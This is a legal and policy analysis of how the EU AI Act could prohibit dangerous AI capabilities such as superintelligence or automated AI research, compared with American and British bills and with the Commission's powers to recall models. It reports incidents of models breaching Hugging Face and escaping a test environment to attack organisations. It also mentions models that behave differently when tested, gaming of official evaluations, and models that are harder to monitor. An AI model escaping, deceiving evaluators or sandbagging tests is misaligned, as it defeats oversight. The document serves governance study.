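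A use ban would fit this danger better than the safeguard condition. Lawmakers could prohibit using an AI system to design or train a more capable one unless a person approves each important stage. The ban would apply to an activity, as most Article 5 prohibitions do, and the same model could remain on sale for other work.

For superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, a clause would have to name the capability directly:

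> placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system whose cognitive abilities exceed those of humans in most fields.

Adding the safeguard condition would change the meaning of this clause, because it would permit superintelligence with adequate safeguards. People who believe such safeguards are possible might want that. Supporters of an outright ban generally do not think anyone can guarantee them, so they would have to leave the condition out.

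The harm might also come before any of the three events that trigger Article 5. A model could escape during training or testing, or a company could automate its research with a model it never sells. A clause about marketing would then apply too late, unless lawmakers extended it to development.

### The American and British bills

Legislators outside the EU proposed capability bans in two bills in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* attributes to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Neither bill has become law. The British government opposes Sobel's bill, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No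 10 says no*, and bills from individual members rarely pass.

According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the American bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, words the first definition more broadly, including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A company could plausibly argue that its current model does not outperform people at most tasks, but it would find it much harder to deny that the model matches them at a broad range of tasks.

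The bill would also prohibit systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The six listed traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, including inside a company.

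Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw existing models, since the sponsors' own press release says today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The bill's wording seems to support this objection. The trait of deceiving humans is even broader, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie. Supporters may welcome a ban on current frontier models, but the bill's list of traits would not distinguish well between future superintelligence and AI already in use.

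A separate part of the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set rules. The AI Act uses the same number to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities.

ControlAI's draft of Sobel's bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment with a different definition, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes as covering systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

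No one could safely test whether a system can overpower an army, so the draft relies mainly on earlier signs. It names four "precursor skills": cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring financial resources and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill without a person meaningfully directing the important steps. An agent that chose and carried out a cyberattack by itself would therefore count, but a chatbot that helped a hacker would not.

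Under ControlAI's draft, a person may not intentionally carry out work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, or recklessly risk developing superintelligence. The maximum penalty for an individual is life imprisonment. The offence does not require a system to reach any particular level of skill. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, so on its face the offence could apply to a small security firm that made a mediocre hacking agent somewhat better.

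The draft also rejects the approach that EU lawmakers took in 2026. A court deciding whether a developer was reckless may consider extra precautions, but not those designed to manage the risks of superintelligence instead of preventing its development. Strong containment would therefore not count in the developer's favour. Someone accused of intentional development also could not rely on having followed a voluntary code of practice.

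The American bill prohibits systems capable of automated AI research, while ControlAI's British draft prohibits the activity itself. The draft defines this activity as the pursuit of AI research by systems acting with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it sets or materially influences the goals or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Under this rule, a laboratory could use a very capable model to write experimental code as long as people approved its plans. ControlAI's wording would fit Article 5 more easily because it describes something people do with AI.

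Some proposals for international treaties do not require measuring superintelligence directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as AI capable of destroying humanity, but presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build it. Inspectors would only have to show that the developer had exceeded the limits without permission.

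### What evaluations can establish

Enforcing a capability ban requires finding out what a system can do. Evaluators usually give it a set of tasks and record how many it completes. Completing a task is strong evidence that the system has the ability under those conditions, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because better instructions, more time or additional tools might have produced a success. An authority could therefore prove some breaches, but a provider could rarely prove that its model lacked a prohibited ability.

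For the same reason, a model's legal status could change after release without anyone retraining it. Suppose a provider tests a model thoroughly and finds no dangerous hacking ability, but six months later a hobbyist connects it to new software that lets it break into networks. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the model alone or the model with any tools someone might add. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the American sponsors' summary suggests the second, but leaves unclear how much modification counts as easy.

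Some abilities are also too dangerous or unethical to test in full. Evaluators can ask a model questions about virology or have it plan parts of an experiment, but they will not let it help build a weapon to see whether the weapon works, so they must infer the real ability from safer tests. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which is a particular problem when the ability is deception or escape.

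A recent study of AI progress shows how far measurement can settle a legal question. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR compared the recent progress of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks with their progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, according to Reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If this is right, AI raised the pace by more than 50%.

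That is substantial evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it does not establish that a particular system can "greatly accelerate" research in the American bill's sense, because no measurement can determine how much counts as "greatly". The estimate also covers a whole company's progress, whereas the bill prohibits individual systems, so a prosecutor would still have to show which model had the prohibited trait. And well-specified tasks have clear goals, while much research is deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

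The same estimate would be even less useful to a court under the British draft, because the court would need to know whether people had approved the research plans in advance. It would look for evidence of that in the company's records. Prohibiting an activity has a practical advantage here, since records of who approved what are easier to examine than a model's hidden abilities.

Another American bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the government gather evidence first. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Department of Energy would evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days. This programme could produce better tests before lawmakers made anyone's freedom depend on them.

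### Whether a capability ban would be certain enough

EU law requires rules to be clear and predictable enough for people to know their obligations. This requirement is especially strict for penalties, and fines for breaching Article 5 could be criminal in nature. Lawmakers may still use general terms that courts later clarify. Article 5 already contains several, including "significant harm" and "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so a capability ban would not fail merely because it left some cases unclear.

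The more serious difficulty is that a provider cannot be sure before training a model what the model will be able to do, although it knows its own intended purpose and can test its safeguards before release. A capability ban that applied only when a system went on the market would let the provider test first. If the ban applied to development, a company might discover that it had broken the law only after the model was finished. A rule against recklessness, as in the British draft, would partly address this, because it would punish a developer for taking an unreasonable risk rather than for every unexpected result.

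*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, should set firm thresholds. It objects to defining the prohibited technology as whatever might lead to human extinction, because the law has to intervene before that happens. It recommends prohibiting concrete precursors, as nuclear treaties do, and holding developers liable regardless of their intentions.

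Training scale offers the firmest threshold because a developer can calculate it in advance and an inspector can check it against hardware records. But it measures danger only indirectly. As training methods improve, a model below the limit may acquire abilities that once required far more computation. A large model trained for a narrow scientific purpose, meanwhile, may pose little threat. A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would target the danger directly, but a developer could hardly tell which research it permitted.

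A capability ban in Article 5 would be more likely to meet the requirement if it named a specific ability, a level of performance and an official test. For example, lawmakers could prohibit marketing a system that breaks into a specified share of well-defended test networks without human help. The Commission might then be able to update the technical details by delegated act.

A more precise rule would be easier to evade, however, because companies could train a model to fail the official test while leaving much of the underlying ability intact. To prevent this, ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a system without the company watching and forbid the company to keep or copy the test's details. But if the standard itself were secret, companies could not know whether they were complying. A workable compromise would be for the authority to publish the skills it tests and the threshold,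 but keep the exact tasks secret.

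## Whether Article 5 can reach models and their development

Every prohibition in Article 5 concerns an AI system and applies only once someone markets the system, puts it into service or uses it. A frontier model is one component of an AI system, and its developer may train it for months and then use it internally before giving anyone else access. A capability ban written like the existing entries would cover a chatbot on sale. Other parts of the Act determine whether the ban could also cover the model alone, a system that never leaves the company, or training, which also depends on the EU's treaties.

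### When a model becomes part of a system

A model by itself is mainly a large set of numbers called parameters. As Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), the Commission considers that an AI system also needs hardware and software, including an interface.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists the Commission's examples of ways a developer can place a model on the EU market, which include an API (a connection through which other programs send requests), a public catalogue, a copy on a customer's own servers, a web chatbot and a mobile app. Only some of these also supply a system. A chatbot or an app does, and an API probably does too, since the developer runs the model on its own machines and sends back the results. A download of the parameters alone probably does not, because the recipient gets neither a machine nor an interface.

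A ban limited to systems would therefore let a developer publish the parameters of a model with a prohibited capability. No one would break the law until a company built a product on them. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding "or a general-purpose AI model" to the new entry. They would not need to change the Act's scope, because Article 2 already applies the Act to anyone who places such a model on the EU market.

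They would also have to say who enforces the ban. The AI Office already supervises most systems that companies build on their own models. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's exclusive power over models themselves comes from Article 88, which concerns the duties in Chapter V. Neither arrangement would clearly cover a model prohibited by Article 5.

A company that builds its own model into a system, then markets that system or puts it into service, is responsible for both, because Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market too. When one company develops the model and another markets the system, the one that markets the system is the provider for the purposes of Article 5. If a start-up sold a hacking agent based on another company's model, a ban on such agents would bind the start-up, and the model's developer would normally be responsible only for its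 duties under Chapter V.

A capability ban could be hard to apply to retrained models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. That threshold sensibly spares thousands of small developers from documenting a model they barely changed, but it would work badly for a capability ban, because a short round of retraining on the right data may be enough to add a dangerous ability. If the person who did this published only the altered parameters, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible, because the original developer released a model without the ability and the person who added it would not count as a provider.

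### Exclusions a new prohibition would inherit

The exclusions in Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act apply to the whole law, so they would limit a new prohibition unless lawmakers changed them too. The exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover practices prohibited under Article 5, so developers cannot avoid a prohibition by releasing a system as open source. Three other exclusions matter more, and the Digital Omnibus did not change them.

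Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. A hacking agent on general sale would stay within the Act even if an army bought it, but an agent built only for that army would not. The Act does not define national security, although Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines on Article 5 do.

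The AI Act's exclusion of military and national security systems would seriously limit a ban on cyberattack or weapons capabilities, since governments are among the most likely buyers. Lawmakers could remove only part of the exclusion, because the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. The Act therefore probably could not forbid a national intelligence service from building a system for its own work. Article 2(3) excludes military systems but, unlike the exclusions for research, does not mention models. If lawmakers extended a prohibition to models, they would need to decide whether it covers a model that a contractor supplies only to an army.

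Article 2(6) excludes from the Act systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general chatbot that also helps chemists does not qualify, because research is not its only purpose. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a system that a company builds solely to do AI research.

Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either. To tell them apart, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also treats the two separately. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the failure would count as scientific research. A system that finds more efficient ways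 to train a company's next commercial model would count as product-oriented research and so stay within the Act.

The analogy is sensible, but a court need not follow it. Pistillo concedes that some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and that a finding may serve both science and products. Other scholars, including Michèle Finck, compare the AI Act with the EU's data protection law, under whose preamble scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. A company could use that reading to argue that automated AI research is science. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, worry instead that the Act's obligations can reach ordinary AI researchers despite the exclusions. Because scholars differ so widely, a prohibition on automated AI research would need its own rule on what counts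 as science.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. This is the main obstacle to a ban on training. Pistillo notes that the exclusion might cover everything from early planning to the final safety training, or only some of these steps, but the large initial training run seems to be development on any reading. If lawmakers added a training ban to Article 5 without changing Article 2(8), the two would contradict each other. A court might give priority to the more specific rule, but given the size of the fines, lawmakers would be wiser to amend both.

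The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The EU also specifies that companies testing high-risk systems outside the laboratory remain bound by Article 5. A developer that tested an experimental agent on the open internet might therefore be unable to rely on the exclusion, even if it had no plans to release the agent.

The Act does cover development to some extent. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's view that a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", and some duties in Chapter V apply from early in that lifecycle. But those duties depend on the company planning to place the model on the EU market. A training ban would have to apply even if the company had no such plan.

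### Systems that never leave the company

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Pistillo records that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that METR found in early 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Staff may use these models for legal or personnel work, or to help design and train the next model.

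The Act does not mention this practice, which the industry calls internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Internal deployment EU AI Act*, a summary of an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, describes internal models and systems as "not obviously within the scope" of the Act. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

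The Act's text supports reading Article 5 to cover AI systems deployed internally. A company can put a system into service for its own use in the Union, and neither the definition of "putting into service" nor that of "deployer" requires an outside customer.

The dispute is mainly about models. Article 2(1) mentions putting into service only for systems, and applies the Act to models only when a provider places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A narrower scope for models would also match the lighter duties the Act sets for them.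 Pistillo cites a commentary by Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, who describe those duties as a "light" version of the duties for systems.

The best argument on the other side comes from the same recital, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider integrates it into a system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful work in a company without tools, permissions and an interface, so Pistillo concludes that most internal models would meet this condition. The opposite reading would also have the odd result that the Act would apply to internal systems based on weak, specialised models but not to those based on the most capable ones.

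Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that a company places a model on the market whenever it makes the model available for its own business. The definition of commercial activity in the EU's deforestation law supports this. But, as Pistillo admits, the argument stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and removes most of the difference between that and "putting into service".

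The European Commission takes a position between the two sides. It counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in a process that is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affects people's rights in the Union. This view does not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it. It is unclear whether the view covers automated AI research. A company whose internal model writes most of the training code for its next product might find it hard to deny that this work is essential, but it could reply that its current products run without it.

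A prohibition in Article 5 could avoid much of this argument. The exception in recital 97 concerns the duties for models, so it would not limit a ban on putting a system into service. Lawmakers could therefore prohibit internal systems with a given capability without first settling when Chapter V applies to internal models. They would still have to address the exclusion for scientific research.

Geography would be the bigger problem, because many frontier developers are American. A company that runs a system in California for its staff there does not supply it for use in the Union. The Act also applies to companies abroad if someone uses their system's output in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign provider that shares its system's research results with staff in the EU, who then use them there. The provider could avoid being covered this way by not sharing the results with those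 staff.

The AI Office would normally supervise a ban on internal deployment, since the same company would develop the model, build the system and use it. The Office can enter business premises, examine data and records, and order companies to provide access to their systems. But it can inspect only premises in the Union, so the ban would constrain European developers much more than American or Chinese ones.

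### Whether the Treaty allows a ban on training

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act relies mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets lawmakers harmonise national rules to improve the internal market. A second basis, Article 16, supports its rules on personal data in policing. The EU cited only Article 114 for the Digital Omnibus, which added two prohibitions in 2026.

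The leading case on the limits of Article 114 is C-376/98, known as *Tobacco Advertising*. A 1998 EU directive banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany sued, and in October 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the whole directive. The Court held that Article 114's predecessor gave the EU no general power to regulate the internal market. A law must genuinely improve how that market works, by removing obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. Differences between national rules are not enough by themselves. Lawmakers may act to prevent future obstacles only if those obstacles are likely.

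The Court accepted that a ban on tobacco advertisements in newspapers and magazines could meet this test, because publications cross borders and national rules on advertising were diverging. It found that banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays would not help trade. Protecting health could be a decisive reason for the law, but only if the law also had the required link to the market.

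A ban on releasing or selling a system passes this test fairly easily. In 2004 the Court upheld an EU ban on selling snus, a tobacco that users place in the mouth, because member states had adopted different rules about it. A training run looks more like the ashtray. It may take place in a single data centre, and the resulting model may never go on sale, so banning it would not obviously help cross-border trade.

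Supporters of a ban could answer that national bans would differ. If one country prohibited training above a certain scale and its neighbour did not, developers would move, and cloud providers would face different rules in each country. Smuha explains that fear of such divergence was one of the two main reasons for the AI Act, and according to recital 3, some member states had already explored national rules. The argument would be much stronger if governments had adopted or announced training bans than if lawmakers only speculated that they might.

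The Act makes this argument harder to assess because it leaves unclear whether member states may restrict training. According to recital 1, they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. If that covers training, member states cannot lawfully adopt diverging bans. But Article 2(8) places development before release outside the Act, which suggests that member states remain free to regulate it. If they are free to do so, the EU can point to the risk that national rules will diverge.

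If they do not, supporters could also present a training ban as an adaptation of the existing AI Act. In Case C-482/17, the Czech Republic challenged a 2017 directive that tightened the rules on acquiring and possessing firearms and banned some semi-automatic weapons for most civilians. The Court upheld the directive in 2019, ruling that once an internal-market law has removed obstacles to trade, lawmakers may adapt it to new circumstances and knowledge to protect the public.

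The firearms case also shows that Article 114 can support limits on possession. A 2019 EU regulation with the same legal basis bans the public from possessing certain chemicals used in home-made explosives. A finished model resembles these goods in one important way, since anyone who has it can copy it and pass it on. A ban on possessing a model with a prohibited capability would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on training one.

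The closest precedent for a training ban is Case C-491/01 (2002), in which the Court upheld a ban on manufacturing high-tar cigarettes in the EU, even for export. It accepted that exported cigarettes might return illegally and undermine the ban on selling them inside the Union. By the same reasoning, lawmakers could prohibit training a model that nobody may lawfully release, because a thief or a careless employee could put it into circulation.

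That reasoning would support a training ban that backs up a ban on release, particularly for commercial developers. It would be much weaker support for banning a university experiment on an isolated computer, or for a general halt to large training runs regardless of what the models could do. Many supporters of training bans mainly fear that a model will escape human control inside the laboratory, the danger least connected to trade. The Court might still accept that danger as the main motive for a law, but only if the law also had a separate and real market purpose.

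Lawmakers could base the training ban on Article 352 TFEU, which allows the EU to pursue its objectives when no other provision gives it the power to act. Article 352 requires unanimity in the Council and Parliament's consent, so any government could block the ban. Lawmakers could also put the ban in a separate law, so that the rest of the AI Act would not be annulled with it. In *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court annulled even the parts of the directive that might have been lawful, because it could not separate them from the rest without rewriting the text.

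### Four possible bans

Each ban in the table is assumed to name a capability and apply to civilian AI. "Fits" means lawmakers could add the ban to Article 5 without changing how the article works.

| Ban on | Fit with Article 5 as it stands | Other articles to change | Treaty question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Fits for systems. A ban on releasing bare models would have to name models as well. | None for systems. For models, the rules on who supervises and enforces. | Little doubt under Article 114 |
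| Use | Fits, because use is already a trigger. | None, unless the ban should cover purely personal use. | Little doubt under Article 114 |
| Internal deployment | Probably fits for systems put into service in the EU. | Article 2(6), to stop companies from presenting product development as science. | Some doubt if the system has no link to products or services on the EU market |
| Training | Does not fit, because training comes before all three triggers. | Article 2(8), probably Article 2(6), and the rules on supervision. | Serious doubt, least where the ban prevents evasion of a ban on release |

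## What the Act can already do about a dangerous model

Some of the AI Act's rules already depend on what a model can do. Chapter V places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a provider withdraw such a model from the EU market. These rules apply to models themselves, whereas Article 5 covers only AI systems. In the first four months, the Commission used its powers only to ask companies for information.

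### How the Act identifies the most capable models

The extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve. An ability to break into computer networks might put a model at the frontier one year and be commonplace two years later, but just as dangerous. Specialised models fall outside Chapter V, so a program that could design toxic proteins but do little else would not have these duties.

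Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the Commission doesn't have to test every large model. A provider can contest this presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must show from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk.

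The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation used in training. They also include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach among businesses in the EU, so a model trained with little computation can still qualify.

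The Commission can use delegated acts to update the threshold and to add benchmarks and indicators, such as a test of hacking ability.

*Article 51* gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for updating the computation threshold. If algorithms keep improving, frontier models may eventually need less computation than the current threshold, and the Commission would have to either lower it or test or designate those models one by one. The Commission can lower the threshold by delegated act, whereas lawmakers might need a new law to correct an outdated ban on large training runs.

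### What providers must do

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the duties of providers whose models pose systemic risk. A provider must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

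The European Commission says the duties in Chapter V address large-scale harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The chapter therefore deals directly with the dangers that the rationale for Article 5 leaves out.

Article 55 does not limit how dangerous a model may be. The closest thing to a limit is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission, led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, wrote its safety and security chapter.

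Under the Code's fourth commitment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a company must set criteria for acceptable risk, including measurable tiers based on what the model can do. It must judge its model against these criteria and use the result to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold the model back or withdraw it, or add safeguards and assess it again.

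This resembles a capability ban, except that each company writes its own. Two companies could set different limits for the same hacking ability, and the stricter one might lose customers to the other. A company can also release a model with a dangerous ability if it judges its safeguards strong enough. The 2026 deepfake ban also takes safeguards into account, but under the Code the provider is the first to judge whether they are sufficient.

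The Code also covers who makes that judgement. Under its eighth commitment, a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). This can stop a product team from approving its own model unchecked, but everyone involved may still work for the company that profits from the release.

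Providers can decline to sign the Code. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission can start by requesting the documents a provider has to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.

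If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting the Board. *Article 92* allows it to use independent experts and to demand access to the model, including the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds that this access can include the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. The provider may also have to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

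The European Commission's *Article 93* then allows the Commission to request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties for general-purpose models;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

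Only the second item mentions an evaluation. Read literally, Article 93 would let the Commission demand a recall, a harsher measure, without first completing an evaluation. A court would still ask whether the recall was necessary and appropriate, and the Commission would struggle to show this without strong evidence about the model. An evaluation will therefore probably come first unless the danger is already obvious.

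The word "request" is also misleading, because the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is the same as for other breaches by model providers.

Many cases may end in a settlement. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and take no further action.

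A recital reproduced by Springlex, a legal documentation site, gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. That article requires an authority to state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, although it can act sooner in urgent cases. Providers can also challenge any Commission decision under the Act before the Court of Justice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms.

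The Commission must follow a stricter procedure to impose a fine. It must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written answer and, on request, give access to the file. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In its implementing regulation, the European Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to the provider having broken the Act.

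A provider could dispute the Commission's power to impose interim bans, which no court has ruled on. The implementing regulation rests on two provisions of the Act, one about how to conduct evaluations and the other about procedure and safeguards in cases that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim bans, and a provider could argue that only lawmakers can create a power to block a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only specifies when it may do so.

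### The first four months of enforcement

The rules for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but no one could enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not demand information, access or a recall until 2 August 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel in the meantime. But the Commission announced only around the end of 2025 that the panel had "recently held its first meeting", so the panel can have done little to fill the gap.

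Two serious incidents became public around the time the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents,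 how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Such a change would matter for the Code as well as for these two companies, because a provider that cannot follow what its model is doing cannot reliably judge whether the risk is acceptable.

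Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had not publicly requested any measure under Article 93.

The cases may depend on whether the Act applies at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act excludes research and most testing before release. Bloomberg's sources believed the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had doubted this in October.

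Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. That duty would make little sense if all development were exempt. But it binds only providers that the Act already covers, so the Commission would have a much stronger case over a model later sold in the EU than over one that was never released.

Uuk reports that three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote to EU leaders with two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as compute use and evaluation results.

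The AI Office is small for this task. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures in reply to an MEP who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, and the Office can also draw on outside experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Still, a few dozen people have to follow every frontier developer, and a full evaluation of one model could occupy many of them.

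The four-month delay shows that a power to recall a model does not guarantee a quick recall, even after its developer has admitted a serious incident. Four months is admittedly a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company, and an early mistake could lead to a damaging defeat in court.

### An order against one model and a general ban

The Commission can request a recall without a proposal, a vote or months of negotiation. The deepfake ban took almost ten months from the French and Spanish texts to its first day of application, even though lawmakers could add it to a law already under discussion. Once in force, though, a ban is faster, because it applies immediately to every new model, including those the AI Office has not examined. Under Article 93, the Office needs a separate case for each model.

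An Article 93 measure and a capability ban both require evidence of what a model can do. Under Article 93, the Commission must also justify its measure in light of the risk, usually by showing that the safeguards are too weak. A capability ban would remove the need for that justification, since lawmakers would already have decided that no safeguard is enough. But they would need convincing evidence about a whole class of models, including some that nobody has built yet.

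A precise ban would make it easier for companies to plan. A developer that knows an ability is illegal can avoid spending money on it, whereas Article 93's "necessary and appropriate" standard gives little indication of when the Commission will step in. The Code reduces this uncertainty, because a company that exceeds its own limits can expect questions. A vaguely worded ban, such as one on models that "could lead to" superintelligence, would be less predictable than Article 93.

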